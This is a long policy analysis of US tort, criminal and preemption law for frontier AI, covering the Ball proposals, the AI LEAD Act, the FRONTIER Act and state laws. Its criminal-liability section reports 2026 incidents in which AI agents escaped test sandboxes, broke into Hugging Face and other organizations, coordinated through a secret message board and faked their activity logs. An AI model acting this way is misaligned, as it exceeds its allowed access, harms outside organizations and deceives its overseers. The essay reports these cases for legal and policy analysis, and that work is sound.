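State tort law already exists and doesn't require Congress to pass a bill or fund an agency. If CAISI never gets the money in its budget request, an injured person can still sue. Tort law also has no training-compute threshold, so a negligence claim can cover the smaller models that Newsom worried about.

Tort law can also respond to harms that no legislator or regulator foresaw, so a developer that ignores a newly discovered danger in its model risks liability even if no rule mentions that danger. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works best when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and works badly when an accident could cost more than a company owns. Both conditions are likely to hold in frontier AI. That supports keeping liability for most harms and adding regulation, compulsory insurance or a public fund for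 the largest ones.

Ball agrees that common law can adapt to harms as they appear, which he often prefers to laws about imagined risks. But he adds that most tort cases end in settlement or dismissal, so few produce a ruling that other courts can use. A suit that does reach an appeal can take several years, by which time the model in dispute would be obsolete. Some rulings would still be useful, such as one on whether developers have to watch for customers who are planning attacks. Disasters may also be too rare for courts to learn much from them, as they are for legislatures.

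Lawsuits can also bring out information before a verdict. A victim whose case survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand internal emails and test results that no state frontier law requires developers to publish. Much of this may stay confidential, especially after a settlement, but the prospect of handing it over gives a company a reason to take internal warnings seriously.

State liability rules also fit a federal system better than state rules on how to train a model. Virginia's liability rule mainly governs damage in Virginia, so Massachusetts can compensate its own residents more generously without changing what Virginians receive. Each state's rule still affects the care developers take everywhere, because they would respond to the total they expect to owe. But no state has to write the rule for all fifty, as California might if it set training standards.

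### Who would pay under the federal proposals

Congress has both raised and lowered liability, and proposals for AI differ just as widely. A 1908 law let injured railroad workers recover damages even if they were partly at fault, which many states' rules had prevented. A 2005 law bars most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns.

| Proposal | Main change | Who would bear the loss in the twelve-state example |
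|---|---|---|
| Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024 | Courts presume that users are responsible for what they do with a model | The owners and their insurers, unless they can rebut the presumption |
| Ball, 2025 | Victims can't sue a certified developer in tort over a user's misuse | The owners and their insurers, if the developer was certified and not grossly negligent |
| White House framework, 2026 | Limits developers' liability for other people's unlawful acts | The owners and their insurers |
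| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | New federal product liability claim, with stronger state protections left in place | The developer, or in some cases a company that deployed the model |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Immunity for licensed verifiers | The developer under state law, with the rest falling on the owners and insurers; the verifier pays nothing |

Ball and Rozenshtein would bar states from creating liability rules for developers beyond a rebuttable presumption that users are responsible. They compare AI with cars, where people can tell whether a crash happened because the driver was looking at a phone or because the brakes failed. Nobody can yet make that distinction for AI, and they fear that imposing liability early in the car's history would have kept cars from being developed rather than made them safer. They say they don't want complete immunity like that of Section 230, the 1996 law that protects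 websites from most claims over what users post.

The effect of the presumption depends on the evidence needed to rebut it. Victims already have to prove that a developer was negligent. If the same proof rebutted the presumption, the law would hardly change. If Congress demanded stronger evidence, or proof that the developer had known about the particular attacker, most victims would lose.

In Ball's later plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers yearly. A developer that chose to join would gain protection from tort suits over users' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of its models and under statutes such as consumer protection laws. If the government revoked a private body's license, every developer that body had certified would lose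 protection. This rule is meant to discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient body.

Ball justifies this by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, he writes, and an electric utility isn't liable for crimes people commit with its power. He also imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the person selling the water should be liable for everything the drinkers ever do.

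The comparison with utilities overlooks how much a frontier developer can control. An electric utility can't see whether a customer is using its power to write malware, but a developer can refuse the request, look for suspicious patterns and close the account. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. A negligence rule would make a developer liable only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions. Ball's argument is stronger for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release. He fears that any liability for misuse would make those developers pay no matter how careful they had been.

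Victims do not choose whether the developer joins. They would give up a claim for ordinary negligence in exchange for better safety standards, and they would benefit only if the audits prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. Ball offers an alternative in which full protection covers only incidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, courts would either presume that the developer had taken reasonable care or give it no protection. The owners in the twelve-state example could then try to sue. But the victims of a $490 million attack could not, and Ball recognizes that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any trial.

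Two Republican proposals from March 2026 show that federal liability rules could differ greatly. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a set of recommendations to Congress. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the framework calls for restricting developers' liability for unlawful acts that third parties commit with their systems. This is narrower than preempting every state law on developer liability, since it would not cover a model that did damage without anyone breaking the law. But it would cover the attack on the power plants, so the owners could collect only from the attacker, whom they can't find.

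Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a 291-page draft that also limits state regulation of AI. Crossan and colleagues note that it covers developers' duties of care and product liability. Blackburn and the White House both want national rules, but the law firm Alston & Bird lists developer liability among the notable differences between their positions.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would increase liability. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over careless design, poor warnings or broken promises about the product. A developer would also be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if the user misused the system in a reasonably foreseeable way. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley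 compares this with parents' right to sue the maker of a defective toy car.

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill also lets the victim collect from the deployer, meaning whoever used or operated the system. For example, if the attacker reached the model through another company's coding app and the developer went bankrupt, the owners might have a claim against the app company for the full amount the developer would have owed. This gives businesses a reason to buy models from developers that can pay. It could also ruin a small company that did nothing wrong, since its right to recover the money from a bankrupt developer would be worth little.

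A drafting problem in the AI LEAD Act could keep businesses in the example from suing under it. The Act counts financial injury as harm, which would help the businesses that lost $800 million. But the section that creates the claim allows only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals to sue. A court might hold that a power company is not an individual, and the company would then have to rely on state law.

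The bill would not make liability uniform, although its sponsors say that unpredictable liability endangers both the public and industry. It would override only state laws that conflict with it and would let states keep stronger protections. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes it as a safety net of minimal protection. A developer would face the new federal claim along with any claims that stricter states allowed, including for harms that happened before the bill became law.

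The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would protect the independent verification organizations that would assess the largest developers. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If a catastrophe happened with a model that a licensed verifier had assessed, victims could not sue the verifier under federal or state law unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

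Nobody was hurt in the twelve-state example, so the exception would not apply. The verifier would owe the owners nothing, even if it had knowingly lied about the developer's safeguards. Its main risk would be losing its license. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the verifiers' duties and the penalties for developers but does not mention this immunity.

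Without the immunity, a small auditing firm could not survive a share of a $2 billion claim, and few firms would apply for a license if insurers would not cover such claims. But the risk of a lawsuit is one of the few pressures that could make a verifier strict with the company that pays it. Congress could instead cap the damages a verifier owes at the amount of insurance it must carry, and leave it fully liable for deliberate lies. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his plan.

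The FRONTIER Act would give developers less protection from liability than Ball's plan. The Act would preempt state laws that impose new obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but it preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. Ordinary negligence claims should therefore survive. A state statute that made developers strictly liable for catastrophic damage might also survive because it would not concern disclosure, audits or reports, though developers could argue in court that it indirectly imposes much the same obligations.

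The usual arguments for federal jurisdiction do not help in choosing among these proposals. Frontier models have a national market whether developers, victims or taxpayers pay for the damage from an attack. Someone who wants more liability could reasonably prefer a federal claim like Durbin and Hawley's to current state laws, and those state laws to the White House's plan.

### State limits on liability

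States can protect developers too. Ball would prefer Congress to adopt his plan but designed it so that a state could. California considered something similar in 2025, when an early version of SB 813 would have given privately certified developers a defense against claims for injury and property damage. The law that Newsom approved in 2026 leaves courts to decide whether a favorable review counts as evidence of reasonable care.

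Illinois considered a broader shield. Under SB 3444, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, not if it was merely careless. The legislature enacted SB 315 instead.

A state shield would protect developers less than a federal one. Courts usually apply the law of the place where property damage happened, so SB 3444 would mostly have affected claims over damage in Illinois. If Illinois were one of the four states in the example where the developer owes the attacker's share, the state shield would cut the developer's liability from $540 million to $450 million, while a federal shield would eliminate it. Under the state shield, Illinois owners would lose $90 million in compensation, but owners in the other states could still sue. The state shield would also do little to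 attract developers to Illinois, because a company in San Francisco would get the same protection.

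## Criminal liability and the incidents of 2026

Breaking into a computer is a crime under federal law and in every state. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that pursue a goal by taking actions on a computer, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As of early December, there were no known criminal charges over the attack. Federal and state hacking laws generally require that someone meant to break in, or at least knew about it, and it is doubtful that anyone at OpenAI did either. Making criminal liability for frontier models a federal matter would not remove that requirement unless Congress also redefined the crime.

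### Who can prosecute

States prosecute most crime in the United States, and their courts produce more than nine in ten felony convictions. But Congress can use its commerce power to make most harmful conduct involving computers a federal crime. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, protects nearly every computer connected to the internet, including many in other countries. Other federal statutes cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. States also have their own hacking laws, and a state can charge an attacker with murder if someone dies there.

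Federal and state prosecutors can both charge the same act. Alabama convicted Terance Gamble of possessing a handgun as a convicted felon, and federal prosecutors then charged him over the same gun, adding nearly three years to his time in prison. The Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offense, but in *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that a state crime and a federal crime are separate offenses because each government is a sovereign with its own laws. Under this "dual sovereignty" doctrine, two states can also prosecute the same act.

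States can choose not to use this power. California bars a prosecution if a federal court has already convicted or acquitted the defendant for the same act, and New York has a similar rule with more exceptions. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York, so these two states have the most obvious claim to prosecute the July attack. A federal plea bargain could therefore prevent charges in both states, even if their prosecutors thought the deal too lenient.

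### Intent, employees and agents

Criminal law recognizes several guilty states of mind besides intent. Someone is reckless if they consciously ignore a serious risk, and criminally negligent if they fail to notice a risk that would have been obvious to any reasonable person. The federal hacking law requires the access itself to be intentional. Someone who breaks in intentionally can be guilty of recklessly causing damage, but recklessness does not make an accidental break-in a crime. California's main hacking offenses require that the person acted knowingly.

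The table applies the federal law to invented examples in which an agent enters another company's computers.

| What an engineer at the developer did | State of mind | Guilty of hacking under the federal act? |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to break in | Intent | Yes |
| Watched the agent break in and left it running to see what it would do | Knowledge | Possibly, if a court treats leaving it running as intentional access |
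| Knew that agents had escaped before and repeated the test without fixing the fault | Recklessness | Probably not |
| Never checked whether the test was connected to the internet | Negligence | No |

Prosecutors do not always have to prove direct knowledge. Courts treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. If employees suspected that agents had escaped and avoided reading the logs for that reason, a court might treat them as knowing about the escape.

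Courts decide whether a company is guilty of a crime by looking at what its employees did and thought. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose employees had given illegal discounts on sugar shipments. Under federal law, a company is guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Many states require more for serious crimes, such as proof that a senior manager took part in the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. A company can therefore be easier to convict in federal court.

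These rules don't help prosecutors if an AI agent broke in without anyone deciding that it should. The law does not recognize an agent as a person who can form criminal intent, so a court has no guilty employee whose state of mind it could attribute to the company. Courts do convict people who use an innocent helper, such as a child sent to steal, but prosecutors must still prove that the person intended the theft. OpenAI intended its agents to attack its own computers in a test, which is not a crime. Prosecutors would need evidence that somebody also meant the agents to attack Hugging Face, or knew that they were doing so.

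State law is more useful when people die. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire that nobody intended. A state could bring a similar case if an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, but it would have to prove criminal negligence and trace the deaths to that negligence. The gap in the law is therefore widest for attacks that injure nobody, as in the incidents of 2026. PG&E's fine was only about $3.5 million, so a conviction on its own would not financially threaten a large developer.

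### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests so that it could measure how well its models could hack. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board and secretly used it, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

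Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it. The company said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. Combs (2026) reported that week in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment.

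*What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (Korea Times, 2026) quotes two experts who disagreed about who was to blame. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said it was "a human decision to switch off specific safeguards" and that the agents had followed instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that, as far as anyone could tell, the model "did this hack all by itself". Cools's point could support a finding that OpenAI was careless or even reckless. A prosecutor relying on the hacking laws would also have to answer Shea-Blymyer's point, because it is hard to find a person who meant to attack the target if the agents chose it themselves.

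What OpenAI's staff knew is therefore important, but the independent investigation did not establish it. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations, access to records from June 26 through July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or whether it had responded properly to what it knew. A federal or state grand jury could demand the internal messages that a voluntary investigation leaves out.

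OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This evidence of carelessness could help a civil plaintiff, but monitoring agents badly is very different from sending them to break in.

### Anthropic and the Australian government

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken out of test environments and breached three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company found the breaches itself. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests and that the breaches dated back to April. Neither account says which authorities the company told.

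The reason for each breach would matter in court. If employees connected a test to real computers by mistake, they would have a good defense, because they did not know that the agent was attacking someone else. If the models instead bypassed working barriers, a court would ask whether earlier tests had shown the company that this could happen. Anthropic's disclosure can support either kind of case only if it includes what employees knew in April.

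The third incident involved an OpenAI agent and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The article does not cover who discovered the alleged access or when Australian officials learned of it.

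The location of the computers would not necessarily prevent a prosecution in the United States. The federal hacking law covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications, and California can prosecute some crimes committed partly in the state. Australia could also investigate under its own law. One of the clearest advantages of a federal prosecution is more direct access to foreign evidence, because a California prosecutor who wanted Australian server records would usually have to request them through the US Justice Department, which handles such requests under treaties.

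### Whether California was owed a report

The Hugging Face attack was the first public test of SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover the breaches that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or a May incident in which agents took over a German website.

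In July, Arnold and Llerena had been less certain about Hugging Face. Since nobody was hurt, a report would be due only under the law's exception for deceptive models, and nobody outside the company then knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR reported in late August, after Snow testified, that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to prove. But the exception also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage did not show one. It therefore remains unclear whether SB 53 required a report.

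New York, Hugging Face's home state, had no frontier reporting rule to apply because its law was not yet in force. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, since that bill counted some autonomous model behavior as an incident. But the behavior also had to increase the risk of "critical harm", so OpenAI could have made a similar argument.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, responded by asking California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also says California should ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. A wider reporting duty would help federal and state prosecutors, because they can't investigate breaches they don't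 know about.

### Civil suits and investigations

The strongest known official response so far is a state's civil lawsuit. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

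These claims do not require the state to prove that OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. A public nuisance is a condition that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and the Unfair Competition Law covers unfair business practices as well as fraudulent ones. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

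Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A court might count violations differently, but if it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations and held both named OpenAI entities responsible, they would owe $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. If a court ordered that, it could affect OpenAI more than the civil penalties or a criminal fine would.

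Other states have mostly used civil law too. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). If a court agreed, one state could delay a model for the whole country, which is what Ball and Rozenshtein feared. A private suit also seeks an order to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says that suit has no merit.

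Florida is also criminally investigating OpenAI, but over the use of ChatGPT by a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. The Florida Attorney General says prosecutors opened the investigation after reading the gunman's chat logs. Helping with a crime usually makes someone an accomplice only if they meant to help. If prosecutors rely on that theory, they will need evidence of what people at OpenAI intended, which a chatbot's replies do not prove.

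U.S. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants victims to be able to sue AI companies, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI by September 10 and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Later that month, an FTC official told Reuters that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. A senator can hold hearings and the FTC can bring civil cases, but criminal charges would have to come from the Justice Department. Lau and colleagues report that companies' disclosure of safety incidents is also on the Democrats' oversight agenda for the new Congress.

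### Federal and state prosecutors compared

Federal prosecutors are much better equipped than state prosecutors for a case like Hugging Face. Federal grand juries can demand evidence anywhere in the country, while a state prosecutor often needs another state's help to get records or witnesses there. The FBI has computer investigators, offices in dozens of countries and long-standing contacts with foreign police. If an attack began with a foreign government, federal investigators could also compare the evidence with classified intelligence. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead when an incident raises serious national security concerns, because states often lack the resources and expertise.

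A federal crime also has one definition across the country, which would help a developer whose agents reach computers in many states. But a single definition can still be unclear. Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about whether the hacking law covered employees who misused information they were allowed to see, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that it did not. A federal definition also leaves state crimes in place unless Congress preempts them, so the developer could still face both state and federal charges.

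The main argument for keeping state prosecutors is that they are independent of the president, who controls the Justice Department and can pardon people for federal crimes but not state ones. The current administration has asked AI companies to police themselves, so federal prosecutors might be reluctant to charge one. Much can depend on their decision, as it did with Boeing. In 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with deceiving the FAA about the 737 MAX, and in 2025 it got a judge to dismiss the case after a settlement that many of the crash victims' families opposed.

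State independence also has drawbacks. Most local prosecutors are elected and may expect to gain votes by charging an unpopular company. They can also have far fewer resources than the defendant. In 1980 an Indiana prosecutor with a budget of about $20,000 tried Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a burning Pinto, and the jury acquitted the company. A large state attorney general's office would have more money, but it would still struggle to get evidence from abroad.

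California also has an economic reason to be lenient with developers. The L.A. Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, which suggests that a state can host the industry and still enforce its laws against it. The surplus weakens Ball and Rozenshtein's argument that the state couldn't afford to oversee frontier AI.

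Federal and state prosecutors could form a joint team, which could use the FBI's access to foreign evidence and still let a state bring charges if the Justice Department declined. This works best if the state decides early whether to prosecute, because in California a federal conviction or acquittal would bar a later state prosecution for the same act.

### What a new crime might cover

The argument over criminal law is narrower than the demand for federal "civil and criminal liability" suggests. The three state frontier laws rely on civil penalties, so they contain no special crimes for Congress to preempt. Wiener also removed the perjury threat from SB 1047 before it passed. General state crimes, such as manslaughter and fraud, apply to AI developers as they do to power companies. Federal bills would add some criminal penalties, including for defying emergency orders, but Congress could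 add these without displacing state criminal law.

New state crimes could change this. In September, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). He may be trying to avoid the intent problem. If a company were guilty whenever its chatbot helped with a crime, it could be convicted even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. A law limited to companies that recklessly ignored a danger would be closer to existing crimes such as reckless homicide.

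Legislatures can create crimes that require no intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. He was fined $250. The same rule would be much harsher if it imposed a long prison sentence on an engineer whose AI agent escaped in a way nobody had foreseen.

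The argument for a single federal definition is stronger for a new crime of this kind than for murder or fraud. Developers already know that fraud is illegal in every state, but they don't know how fifty legislatures would define a reckless test of an AI agent. Congress could make it a federal crime to recklessly let an agent break into someone else's computer, and preempt only state crimes that cover the same failure. States could still prosecute a developer if the attack killed someone.

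Creating a new crime might also make companies less willing to report accidents. OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control, far more than outside researchers had found. If prosecutors could use such reports to help convict employees, company lawyers would have a reason to disclose as little as the law allowed. Congress or a state could bar prosecutors from using a promptly filed report as evidence against the people who made it, but still let them bring a case based on other evidence.

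## How the federal bills would divide the work

Congress could preempt state AI law one subject at a time, but its first serious attempt would have covered almost all of it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing their laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. The moratorium came with no federal safety rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort to pass it, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

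Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after a compromise collapsed. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sponsored the amendment that removed it, released her own bill less than nine months later that would limit state AI laws and add protections for children and artists. The vote mainly suggests that senators disliked preempting state laws without offering anything in return. It is weak evidence of their views on frontier safety laws, because no state had enacted one yet.

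### The June draft

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan, a California Republican and a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower ban on state laws, along with federal requirements for developers. For three years, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and pay licensed verifiers to review their safety measures every six months. The draft also proposes $100 million a year for CAISI.

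States would keep their general laws, common-law remedies and rules on what happens after a developer releases a model. They would lose control over how developers build models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that critics consider this the most important part for safety. A state might still forbid a company to offer a model that no outsider has audited, since that rule applies at release. It would have much more trouble defending a rule on how a company tests an unreleased model, although the incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

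The ban would also affect laws that have little to do with catastrophes. Trahan's office said the ban would preempt California's law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. xAI is fighting that law, AB 2013, in court.

The draft's ban would apparently start as soon as the draft became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their plans and hire verifiers. If it became law on July 1, 2027, California would lose its safety-plan rule that day, and the federal replacement might not apply to anyone until July 2028. The ban and the federal duties would both expire in July 2030, so developers would have to follow the federal rules on plans and audits for only about two of the ban's three years.

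The shared expiry date has the advantage of preventing preemption from outlasting the federal standards that justified it, as may happen with car emissions. Congress could still renew the ban and let the duties lapse, but it would have to choose to do so.

### Three tiers of developer

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It would use the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws and give companies more duties as they grow. The table is based on the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

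| | Revenue over the past three years | AI development spending over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety plan, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department |
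| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also have a licensed verifier judge its safety measures at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act would close a gap in the state laws by counting spending as well as revenue. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on AI and earned $60 million in three years would have to publish a safety plan under the Act. California, New York and Illinois would not require one from it, because their heavier duties begin at $500 million of revenue a year.

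The bill would also cover more incidents than SB 53 does. Loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of learning that its agents were responsible.

Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. The bill gives no formula. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass a simple expected-value test, even though many people would reject that risk. The three state laws set no standard for weighing benefits against catastrophic risk.

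A verifier could recommend changes, and the developer would have to respond in writing within 14 days. But the bill has no separate penalty for a developer that ignores the advice. A verifier that thought a catastrophe was imminent would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Emergency orders and state enforcement

The Secretary could then order the developer to stop training, releasing or using the model. This is the largest power the bill would give the federal government, and it goes well beyond CAISI's voluntary tests or anything in the three state laws.

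A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding again that the danger was imminent. Together, one provisional and one final order could delay a model for about four and a half months, which is roughly the time between generations of frontier models.

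A developer that defied an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who broke the order willfully could face ten years in prison. Only the federal government could enforce these orders. The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

State attorneys general would share in ordinary enforcement. Those who opted in would receive developers' incident reports and could sue under the federal law for up to $1 million per violation per day. A large developer that published its safety plan 30 days late might owe $30 million, far more than under any of the three state laws.

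However, the US Attorney General could take over from the states. If the Justice Department sued first, a state could not sue the same company over the same violations. If the state had sued first, a federal suit would pause the state's case, which could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end a strong state case. States could seek larger penalties, but they would lose some of the independence that makes their prosecutors valuable.

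The FRONTIER Act is weakest on funding. It would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for rule-making, licensing and incident reports, but would not authorize any money for the office. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of registration. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the wider June framework, so the bill's sponsors may want to fund the work separately. On its own, the bill would limit state law without paying for the federal staff and computing power that advocates of a federal role say the work requires.

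### Whether Section 9 would void existing laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" about disclosure of how a company handles catastrophic risk, outside audits of that work, or incident reports. These three subjects make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The bill doesn't define "new", and whether the three state laws would survive depends on what the word means. If a new obligation is one that did not exist before, as in ordinary English, the clause would stop later state laws and leave the current ones alone. The drafting history supports this reading, because the June draft would have prevented states from continuing existing laws "in effect" and the sponsors removed those words in July.

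But the sponsors seem to have meant the clause to do more. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. A developer could argue that an obligation is new whenever a state creates it specifically for AI companies, and that Congress would hardly need the word "enforce" if it only wanted to stop states from adopting more laws.

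The developer's reading would make "new" add nothing to the clause, because every statute creates obligations. Courts try to avoid readings that make a word useless, and they usually give little weight to a sponsor's summary. A court could also read "new" to mean additional to the federal duties, in which case California could keep a safety-plan rule that matched the federal one but could not require more.

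The text better supports leaving existing obligations in force, but it is unclear enough that developers could reasonably argue for striking them down. States could not rely on the old presumption that Congress does not intend to override their safety laws, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the presumption doesn't apply to a statute with an express preemption clause.

Even if the three laws survived, states could no longer improve them much. California could not expand its reporting or safety-plan rules to include the monitoring duty that OpenAI has requested, because that would be a new obligation on any reading. New York's office could not add reporting duties either. Illinois adopted its audit requirement in 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028, so if Congress acted in 2027, a developer might argue that those audits were also a new obligation.

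Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so a state that lost a rule under it would not get the rule back until Congress changed the law. Keith reports that Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act", but the three-year limit is in the June draft. Fiefia's complaint that three years is too long applies even more strongly to the FRONTIER Act.

In other ways Section 9 is narrower than the June draft. It would not preempt the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois, and it would preempt AB 2013 only where disclosures about training data concern catastrophic risk. It also has a savings clause for laws that protect children. If Utah passed Fiefia's bill, the state could probably enforce the child-protection plans but not the safety plans.

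A state could perhaps still require safety plans for models below the computing threshold, because under the bill's definitions only a frontier model can pose a "catastrophic risk". But the clause on incident reports covers security incidents involving any AI model, so a state could lose the power to require reports about smaller models that no federal rule covers. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which would make it hard to respond if Newsom was right about the danger of smaller models.

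### Trahan's federal floor

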